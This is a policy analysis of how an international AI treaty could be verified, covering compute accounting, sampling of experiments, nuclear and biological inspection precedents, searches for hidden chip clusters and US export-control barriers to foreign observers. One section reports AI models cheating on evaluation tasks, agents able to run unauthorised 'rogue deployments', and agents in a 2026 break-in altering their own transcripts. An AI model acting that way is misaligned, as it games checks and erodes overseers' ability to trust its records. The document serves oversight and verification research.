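Suppose the parties fail to agree on a cap and a hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 H100 chips. Each chip could in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. The whole laboratory then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If 1% of those operations are unaccounted for in the logs, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ a second, the work of 100 chips.

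At that rate, 10²² operations take 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and 10²⁴ take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The table gives the times for other shares.

| Unaccounted share | Equivalent in chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 29 days | About 8 years |
| 1% | 100 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 5% | 500 | 14 hours | 58 days |

A gap of 1% could easily arise without cheating. Chips fail, jobs crash and restart, and engineers run quick tests they forget to label. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s.

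Annual totals could rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the unexplained share stayed below about 0.8%. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the limit would be about 0.008%, which no large data centre is likely to meet. The laboratory would instead have to assign every chip-hour to a job, every job to an approved experiment, and every idle chip to a cause. The observers would also have to settle discrepancies within a day or two, because a run that needs inspectors' approval could finish by the third day on 1% of the chips. This would be much easier at a 300-chip site, where 1% is three chips, which would need more than three months to reach 10²² FLOP.

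*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this approach compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier reruns some of the jobs, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The reruns need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A cruder check is whether the declared use is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an implausible example, in which a large AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

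Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plants that handle plutonium in bulk. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing without the accounts showing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so it doesn't rely on the accounts alone. Scher and colleagues cite its use of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

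Even perfect chip accounts would miss many new training methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, collected researchers' reports of the computing used to develop 36 methods that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, though some of those needed many chips for a short time. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the 100 missing chips could do in 17 minutes.

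These figures understate the computing power that research requires, because Barnett counted only published experiments and left out the failures. Many ideas that work in a small test also fail in a large one, so a state would eventually need a bigger run to know which of its methods were worth having. Still, an observer who wants to catch a new method early has to read the experiments rather than wait for the method to show up in the computing totals.

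### Reading a sample of the experiments

Suppose a laboratory runs 400 experiments in a year and uses four of them for forbidden purposes. The observers have time to fully review 40, which they choose at random. The chance that they miss all four is 360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397, or about 66%, so the chance that they review at least one is about 34%.

A reviewer may see a diverted experiment without recognising it. If she recognises half of those she sees, each diverted experiment has a 10% chance of review and a 5% chance of discovery. The chance of discovering at least one of the four is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Doubling the sample to 80 would raise this to about 34%, and so would training reviewers to recognise every diverted experiment they saw.

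The observers could do much better by choosing what to read. They might first skim all 400 experiments for warning signs, such as unusually heavy chip use, changes to general training code, or tasks unrelated to the harm under study. Suppose they flag 80 and fully review 40 of those.

| How the observers choose 40 experiments | Chance of reviewing a diverted one | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|
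| At random from all 400 | 34% | 19% |
| From 80 flagged, with all four diverted ones among them | 94% | 69% |
| From 80 flagged, with two diverted ones among them | 75% | 44% |
| From 80 flagged, with none among them | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the danger of relying on warning signs that the host may learn. If the observers reviewed 30 flagged experiments and ten others, their chance of detection would fall from 69% to 57% in the best case but rise from zero to about 6% in the worst. That trade seems worthwhile, mainly because the host could never be sure that an inconspicuous experiment would escape review.

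A colleague on a mixed team would see fewer experiments than the observers but understand them better. If she worked on 20 of the 400 and recognised 90% of any diversions among them, her chance of finding one would be about 17%, close to that of the observers with their random sample. Five such colleagues working on different experiments would together have about a 64% chance. Both figures assume effectively random assignments, which a host with something to hide would not make.

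False alarms are a serious problem in all of these cases. With the random sample, the observers would recognise an average of 0.2 diverted experiments a year. If they also mistook one honest experiment in 50 for a diversion, they would raise about 0.8 false alarms a year, so four out of five accusations would be wrong. After a few wrong accusations, the host would have a fair excuse to ignore the next one. A reviewer who suspects a diversion should therefore request more records before making a formal complaint.

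### Giving observers something to check

Reviewers make these mistakes largely because they are trying to judge purpose, which may not leave any trace in the logs, code or weights. Purpose can even change after the experiment, if a ministry reads the results and sees a new use for them. A treaty can't remove this problem, but it can replace some questions about purpose with questions that reviewers can answer from the records.

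Pre-registration could help insiders notice work that departs from the declared research. Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it starts, so that they can't later choose whichever result looks best. An AI laboratory could register the question, starting model, method, training tasks, staff and largest permitted number of operations. The MIRI draft would already require the full training code and data and an estimate of the computing power for any run above 10²² FLOP. With a registered plan, an engineer could see that mathematics training isn't in it without having to decide whether such training could help a hacking test.

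*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that pre-registration also removes excuses. If a forbidden experiment occurs, either the authority approved something it should have refused, or the laboratory bypassed registration, which is a flagrant violation. This argument is persuasive only when plans are narrow, because a plan "to study cyber risk" would cover almost anything. But if plans are too narrow, researchers will file changes every day and tired reviewers will approve them without reading. The paper expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, and it concedes that nobody can easily predict what a line of research will lead to.

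Limits on scale would help guard against the common excuse that a test needs just a little more training. Each experiment could have its own limit and stopping rule. For example, a run could stop once the model solves a given share of the tasks or training reaches 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, whichever comes first. The limit is difficult to set because one that is too low could give false reassurance. OpenAI trained gpt-oss hard because a weak attempt would have carried the same risk. The laboratory could ask for more compute, but it would have to show observers its first results and make the request before continuing the run.

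Rules on results would cover when the weights must be deleted, where the training tasks go afterwards, and who may read the full findings. An observer can establish that a model still exists on 1 July when the plan required its deletion by 30 June, without knowing why anyone kept it. But she has nothing to report if a state follows every rule and learns from the work.

### What outside evaluators managed in 2025 and 2026

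No published trial has tested whether outsiders can detect a laboratory diverting safety research. The closest evidence comes from METR's work with AI companies, which gave it access voluntarily.

In 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating on tasks. But METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading rested partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". Relying on those answers is reasonable with a cooperative company, but under a treaty an observer would also have to check them.

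In a broader exercise in February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Outsiders can therefore form a substantial judgment about internal use, at least when the company helps. However, any company could have left the exercise without the public learning of it, and METR admits that its need for good relations affected which redactions it contested.

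The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a less encouraging case. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model that caused most of the damage was an internal research prototype not meant for release. An observer with access only to finished models would not have seen it.

The outside investigators learned a great deal once they knew where to look. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack hour by hour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two days on site were not enough, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had reported gaps. Even then, some activity was missing, and agents had altered parts of a small share of the transcripts. The investigators also could not run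 the prototype, as readers noted in a LessWrong discussion of the report. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, adds in his own summary that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its internal investigation.

A treaty observer would have years instead of six days, but she would not start with a known break-in and a list of dates. A cheating host would also be unlikely to give her a second, fuller set of records. She should therefore be able to search the laboratory's systems directly from the day the exemption begins, and to run any registered model herself under supervision. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to have similar access after serious incidents, including being able to run the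 models involved and analyse their training data.

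## Why a clean laboratory does not rule out a hidden programme

Suppose the American engineer and her fellow observers read every experiment in the Chinese laboratory for a year and find nothing wrong. China could still be training a forbidden model in another city, and Washington would learn almost nothing about it from even an accurate report on the laboratory.

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a *correct* declaration, in which everything is true, and a *complete* one, which leaves nothing out. A state that declares 100 kilograms of uranium at one site, and has exactly that amount there, has made a correct declaration. If it also keeps 50 kilograms in a tunnel, the declaration is incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed sites. To check completeness, they have to look for unlisted ones, and they can never be certain they have found them all.

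### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, and found it in place. Their mandate covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. In practice, they worked on the "tacit assumption" that a state's first report was complete, as recalled in an article for the IAEA (2003) by Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that later changed this.

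After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council let the IAEA search Iraq far more widely. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent years secretly working on several methods of enriching uranium and on the design of a bomb. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had had no reason to enter. Before the war, according to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the press had speculated but there was no hard information. National governments held what little other information existed, and the inspectors received edited versions of it only after the war.

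Iraq had also planned to misuse its declared fuel. In 1995 Iraqi officials described a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from the fuel by April 1991, which Allied bombing had stopped in January 1991. The IAEA called this plan "a blatant and readily detectable violation". The agency was judging its own inspections, but the claim is plausible because inspectors counted that fuel regularly. Those counts were unlikely to reveal the programme that had grown for years without using the fuel.

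From 1992, the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspections had to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and it asked for proposals. The agency's staff responded in December 1993 with "Programme 93 + 2", according to a later IAEA paper. In March 1995, the Acronym Institute records, the board separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the board approved in May 1997. Its main measures would have rough counterparts in an AI treaty.

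| Measure under the Additional Protocol | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Information on the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste | Records of every AI chip from factory to scrapyard |
| Short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site | Access to all buildings around a declared laboratory or data centre |
| Information on fuel-cycle research | A register of research close to what the treaty forbids |
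| Information on making and exporting sensitive equipment | Sales records for chips, networking and cooling equipment |
| Environmental samples away from declared sites | None |

Enriched uranium sheds particles that stay on walls and equipment for years, so an inspector can find traces of work that ended long ago. AI research has no equivalent. Once someone has removed the chips from a room, wiping the walls for samples will not reveal what the chips computed.

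The IAEA's analysts now compare a state's declaration with imports, scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments, and they assess the country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Hooper stresses that even this depends on the state's cooperation. South Africa helped the agency through a long and eventually successful check of its first report. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as problems came up, and the agency never reached a conclusion. The protocol is voluntary. By April 2003 the board had approved 78 protocols, of which 32 were in force.

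### What visitors found in Russia's biological institutes

Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, gave British and American officials names and places to ask about. In January 1991 a joint team visited four nominally civilian institutes in the Soviet Union. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and more production equipment than civilian work seemed to require. At Vector, one of the four, a technician told David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, that the institute worked with smallpox virus, but senior staff denied this. Vector did not yet have permission to hold the virus.

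President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in Moscow that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. Russian experts would make similar visits in the other two countries, and the three governments would work out rules for military sites later.

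British and American teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they found production buildings hardened against nuclear attack, which a maker of animal vaccines would be unlikely to need. The visits left little doubt about what the Soviet Union had done, but the teams could not establish whether the work had stopped, because the Defence Ministry's laboratories stayed closed to them.

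The process then broke down over reciprocity. Russian experts visited American sites in 1994, including Pfizer plants, and the drug industry worried about its trade secrets. Russia wanted the same terms of access to Western military sites as it gave to its own. The three governments never agreed on those terms, and the visits ended. An AI agreement that began with civilian laboratories and left military ones for later could fail in the same way, with both sides having given up some secrets without seeing the places that worried them most.

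The United States also had biological work that it had not declared. Rissanen (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, describes three secret projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. American researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, constructed a mock germ factory, and planned to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain that reportedly resisted vaccine. The Pentagon called the work defensive, and therefore legal, but the government had not reported it in its yearly declarations to the United Nations. A few weeks before the revelations, the United States had refused to support a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. After them, critics suspected that it had wanted to avoid scrutiny of these projects.

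An incomplete declaration does not prove that a state is cheating, because the state may have left out lawful research to keep it secret. But a rival that discovers the omission will probably assume cheating. An AI agreement should therefore require states to declare exempt research, even when nobody could object to it.

### How much a clean report should change anyone's mind

A clean report on a declared laboratory is weak evidence about the rest of the country, as invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden programme. If China has one, observers in the declared laboratory still have a 95% chance of filing a clean report. If it doesn't, the chance is 98% rather than 100%, because laboratories that follow the rules sometimes look suspicious.

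If 1,000 countries were in this position, 200 would have a hidden programme, and 190 of those would get a clean report. So would 784 of the 800 countries without one. Of the 974 clean reports, 190, or about 19.5%, would therefore come from countries with a hidden programme. A clean report lowers the estimated chance of a hidden programme by only half a percentage point, from 20% to about 19.5%.

Suppose the government instead searches the country for hidden sites. The search would miss 40% of hidden programmes and wrongly report one in 5% of countries that have none. It would therefore report nothing in 80 of the 200 countries with a programme and in 760 of the 800 without. If it reports nothing, the chance of a hidden programme falls to 80 out of 840, or about 9.5%.

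| Evidence in the illustration | Chance of a hidden programme |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| A clean laboratory report | 19.5% |
| A search that finds nothing | 9.5% |
| Both, if they are independent | 9.3% |
| A search that raises an alarm | 75% |

A quarter of the search's alarms would be false, but it is still more informative than inspecting the laboratory. The search's result depends heavily on whether a hidden programme exists, while the laboratory looks much the same either way.

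Repeating the laboratory check does not help much. Even if ten clean reports in a row were independent, they would lower the estimated probability of a hidden programme only to about 15.5%. The reports would not be independent, because a government that kept its secret programme away from the laboratory in the first year would probably do so in the tenth. Repeated searches have a similar weakness, because a site that one satellite survey missed may escape the next for the same reason.

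### Looking for hidden chips

The size of the hidden site mostly determines how close a real search could come to that imaginary one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. To enforce this, governments would have to find existing clusters and track new chips as factories make them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, while a data centre can be almost anywhere, and a state could spread one training run over several sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Or each chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location,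 so today's chips would need better security first.

New chips are easier to control than those already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Existing chips are harder to trace. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably entered China illegally.

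Governments could also search for the buildings. The table combines the MIRI team's training times with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power use | Signs outside the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
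| 100 | 117 days | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites reliably find only the largest of these sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Electricity records have a similar limit. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip site. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could finish a banned training run in under two weeks, would therefore be hard to find from outside.

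Inspectors might miss even a large site if a state deliberately hid it. A state could put a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of hidden rooms in declared data centres, much like the buildings the inspectors never entered at Tuwaitha. It also warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres, though according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train leading models.

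Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state works to conceal them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They admit that their 10,000-chip figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government relying on them would have to trust abilities that the agencies do not discuss.

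Small research projects are even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls clusters of fewer than eight H100s, which are enough for about half the methods in Barnett's survey, "effectively undetectable". Their owners would not have to register them either, because they fall below the MIRI draft's cap of 16. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a smaller one might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A hidden programme could therefore develop new methods on small, unregistered clusters and need a larger, more visible site only to apply them, and the size of that site would shrink as the methods improved.

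### Looking for people who know

A hidden programme also needs staff. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, so an intelligence service could track many of them individually and look for people who stop publishing or take jobs at companies that sell nothing. The MIRI draft provides for interviews and employment checks in its Article IX, and it would also forbid parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of watching from outside.

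*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most promising ways to find covert projects. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting violations. Payments might also help. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information helps it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues hesitate to include payments because governments may see them as bribes to betray one's country.

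Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear activities in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors found violations. Such a source can direct inspectors to a building that satellite analysts had no reason to suspect. But inspectors cannot count on someone coming forward. The Soviet biological programme ran for a long time before a defector revealed it.

Automation would make informants rarer. As long as AI research needs human experts, a government has to tell many people about a secret programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will be doing much of this research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A few trusted officials with a capable model and a hidden cluster could then do what once took hundreds of researchers. Counting missing experts would therefore be less useful for detecting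 a hidden programme, and finding the chips would matter more.

### Challenge inspections under the MIRI draft

A tip or a satellite image is rarely conclusive, so someone eventually has to enter the building. Article X of the MIRI draft provides for *challenge inspections*, which are visits to a suspected site that its owner has not declared or may have declared falsely. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and each party's territory is subject to at most 20 such inspections a year.

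The article's greatest weakness is that the council must agree by consensus, so an American request to inspect a Chinese building would need China's consent. China would also learn of the suspicion while the council was still discussing it, and could move a 100-chip cluster in a container before the 24 hours began and before anyone could search the trucks.

Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention the inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work against a great power. An AI agreement should still deny the host a right of refusal, because the annual limit on inspections already protects it from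 harassment. Each country could then order its share of the inspections without anyone's approval.

Twenty inspections a year would be enough only with good intelligence. If 200 buildings in a country looked suspicious and one held a hidden cluster, inspecting 20 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it. If informants and electricity records narrowed the list to 40, the chance would be 50%.

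A refusal would also be informative. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could treat a Chinese veto as a reason for sanctions, but it might have no proof to show other countries. It would still have its own intelligence, because Article X lets each country run its own verification effort and requires the technical body to give both countries everything it collects.

### Clues inside the declared laboratory

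Resident observers could help with this search even though they never leave the laboratory. The best precedent is North Korea, which told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples that inspectors took at the declared site indicated that it had done so several times, so there had to be more plutonium, or at least more waste, than North Korea had admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

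An AI observer might find similar contradictions in the staff list. If three of the laboratory's best engineers stop coming to work and their colleagues give different explanations, she can pass their names to an intelligence service, which can find out where they went. She would need a staff list from the first day to recognise who was missing.

Computing power can also go missing. If a supplier's records show that the laboratory received 400 chips and the observer counts 300, somebody has the other 100. Discovering this requires both the supplier's records and her count.

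The most telling clue might be a result that the laboratory could not have produced. New training methods normally leave records of failed attempts. If a colleague introduces one that works the first time, with every setting already right and no earlier experiments in the logs, someone probably developed it elsewhere. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a published paper or a new employee from a private company. An observer can ask about the method, but a member of a mixed team would probably notice it sooner.

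Suppose these clues reduced the chance of a clean report for a country with a hidden programme to 70%, from the 95% in the illustration. One clean report would then lower the estimated probability of a hidden programme from 20% to about 15%. This reduction is still smaller than the one from the search, but it is no longer negligible.

How well observers in the declared laboratory could detect signs of a hidden programme depends on how completely the host can separate the two. A careful government would give the hidden programme its own chips and staff, and keep its results out of the declared laboratory. This would be hard because there are so few top researchers. The hidden programme would have to either do without the best people or employ them in secret, in which case foreign colleagues who knew the field would wonder where they were. Separation gets easier as AI takes over more of the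 research, so these clues would be most useful early in an agreement.

### The danger of false confidence

The opposing worry is that governments will take a clean report on one laboratory as evidence that the whole country is complying. Iraq benefited from this mistake. In 1990 a senior IAEA safeguards official publicly praised its cooperation, which was good at the places the inspectors visited. A state that planned to cheat would have good reason to keep tidy logs and helpful staff at the laboratory it let inspectors see. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

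Politicians may encourage the belief that a clean laboratory rules out a hidden programme. A president who has staked his reputation on the agreement will want to quote ten years of clean reports, and few voters will ask what the observers could not see. Observation also uses money and skilled people that the search for hidden programmes needs. An engineer who can recognise a diverted experiment could instead interview researchers or study purchase records, and the illustration suggests that this may often be a better use of her time.

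The possibility of a hidden programme is a reason to limit what observers claim in their reports, but the declared laboratory still needs observers. It would have dangerous models and a practised team whether or not a hidden programme existed. A hidden programme would also gain most from an unchecked laboratory, because it could freely take methods and staff from there.

The IAEA considers whether a country has diverted declared material separately from whether it has undeclared material. Where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material, it can relax some checks on declared material. Hooper gives the example of plutonium in spent reactor fuel, for which the target time to detect a diversion grew from three months to one year. Stolen spent fuel is of little use in a bomb without a secret plant to process it. By the same reasoning, AI observers could relax somewhat if a thorough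 search had found no hidden clusters, because a leaked training method does less harm when there is nowhere to use it. But a clean laboratory is no reason to search less for hidden clusters.

In countries without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA draws no formal conclusion about whether the country has declared everything, even when inspectors find no problems at the declared sites. Observers in an AI laboratory could follow the same practice. Each report would give their finding on the exemption and state that they had reached no conclusion about the rest of the country.

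## Export control and secrecy laws that keep foreign observers out

Observers can check a declared laboratory only if the host's laws let them in and let the staff show them the work. Suppose the United States and China exchange engineers, with a Chinese engineer going to the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the American engineer from the earlier examples going to a laboratory in China. Both would run into laws on exports, secrets and espionage within days. Very few of those laws forbid the posting outright, but most leave the decision to an official, who today would almost certainly refuse.

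### A Chinese engineer at the American institute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. When the department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it told CAISI to lead unclassified tests for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI therefore depends largely on companies for the models it tests, and a company that objected to a Chinese observer could stop supplying them. CAISI's staff also could not freely share what companies had told them, because the Trade Secrets Act of 1948 makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets unless a law authorises it.

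The engineer would first need permission to enter NIST, and no published rule forbids NIST from granting it. In early 2026 managers told staff, though not in writing, that noncitizens could stay for only three years. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that reviews were to begin in late March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China, and that scientists understood the limit to cover even permanent residents. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected in a letter that this would damage NIST's work with industry. On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote to researchers that there was "no explicit ban" on associates from any country and no time limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). He added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. The agency had tightened access and apparently relaxed it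 within about two months without any change in the law, and it could admit or expel a Chinese observer just as informally.

Once inside the facility, a foreign engineer would come under the *deemed export* rule. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. The engineer could therefore probably walk through the machine hall and count chips, but reading the training code would be a release.

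A release needs a licence only if Commerce controls that technology for the country concerned, or if a special restriction on the recipient applies. Ordinary training code generally has no entry on the control list, while technology for making advanced chips does. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to classify, because the model may produce controlled information when asked. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) warns that a chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking test could release such information to whoever runs it. An observer who reads the results would receive it too.

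Commerce lets companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but it has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that person would have to stay away from the controlled work until Commerce decided. A 1995 executive order sets a 90-day limit for deciding an application or referring it to the president. If the two countries rotated observers every two years, a 90-day wait would take up about an eighth of each posting unless Commerce started its review before the posting began.

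American companies that employ foreigners usually control their access to restricted information with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt such plans, log all staff prompts and model responses, and vet people more closely the more sensitive their access is. The logs would suit a treaty, but the vetting would be a problem because one of its main purposes is to find employees who have continuing contact with a foreign government, and a foreign observer would be working for one.

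### Tests that involve weapons

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department issues under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, are stricter. They cover technical data on weapons, including chemical and biological agents, and the department's policy is to deny licences for China. A laboratory cannot always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under these rules or Commerce's. Just Security suggests that companies may have to exclude Chinese employees from work meant to elicit weapons-related answers. This is a sensible precaution for an employer that has plenty of other work to offer, but it would bar a Chinese treaty observer from the very experiments he came to watch.

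Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons raises a separate problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the government has long held that such data are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them. On that reading, a model's correct answer about a bomb component would be secret. A 1994 amendment allows the president to share some of this information with another country to verify a treaty, under a formal agreement for cooperation. But Congress wrote the amendment for nuclear arms control, and no president is likely to use it to let a Chinese engineer observe tests of a model's knowledge of warheads.

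For other classified work, the engineer would need a security clearance. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for American citizens. An agency may give a foreigner limited access for a specific programme if it needs his special expertise and investigators can check the last ten years of his life. He may see nothing more secret than the government would release to his own country, so a Chinese citizen could see almost nothing. A president could change the order without asking Congress.

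Some of the weapons tests would take place at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The defence act for 2025 restricts entry to the nuclear weapons laboratories for citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the department can waive the restriction in individual cases. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service reports that Congress rejected a broader version covering all 17 national laboratories and instead adopted new screening of their foreign visitors. The act's explanatory statement also allows the partitioning of facilities that do both weapons work and basic science. An AI laboratory could likewise physically separate the exempt project from its other work.

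Congress could close NIST to the engineer in a similar way. Since 2011, a clause called the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes NASA warning grant holders that even papers written with researchers in China might violate it. The clause is in the yearly spending law that also funds NIST, so Congress would only need to add NIST's name to it.

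### Model weights and the orders of June 2026

An observer could check the register of weights against what was in storage without having a copy of the weights, but running a registered model would bring the observer closer to having one. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, added an entry to the export regulations for this case. It controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but the entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

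On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that Commerce's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, and the government has five years to pursue a violation. Staff who relied on such a promise to show weights to a foreign observer would be taking a similar risk.

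Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and removes the entry for weights. The new rule is mostly about chips, but it leaves weights with no listed control of their own. Weights could still count as technology needed for some other controlled item, and restrictions on Chinese military and intelligence users still apply. The old entry would have covered little exempt research, because its threshold was 100 times the MIRI draft's limit on training. It would have mattered only for tests on the largest existing models.

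Commerce can restrict a particular model without a listed control by privately notifying a company by letter that it now needs a licence. It has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

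The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries. The firm found no precedent for using either to restrict all foreigners worldwide. A customer sued on 23 June. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that only sending questions to a model does not release its technology, because the user never sees it, but accepts that direct access to weights probably is a release. An observer in the laboratory would usually have the kind of access that probably counts as a release.

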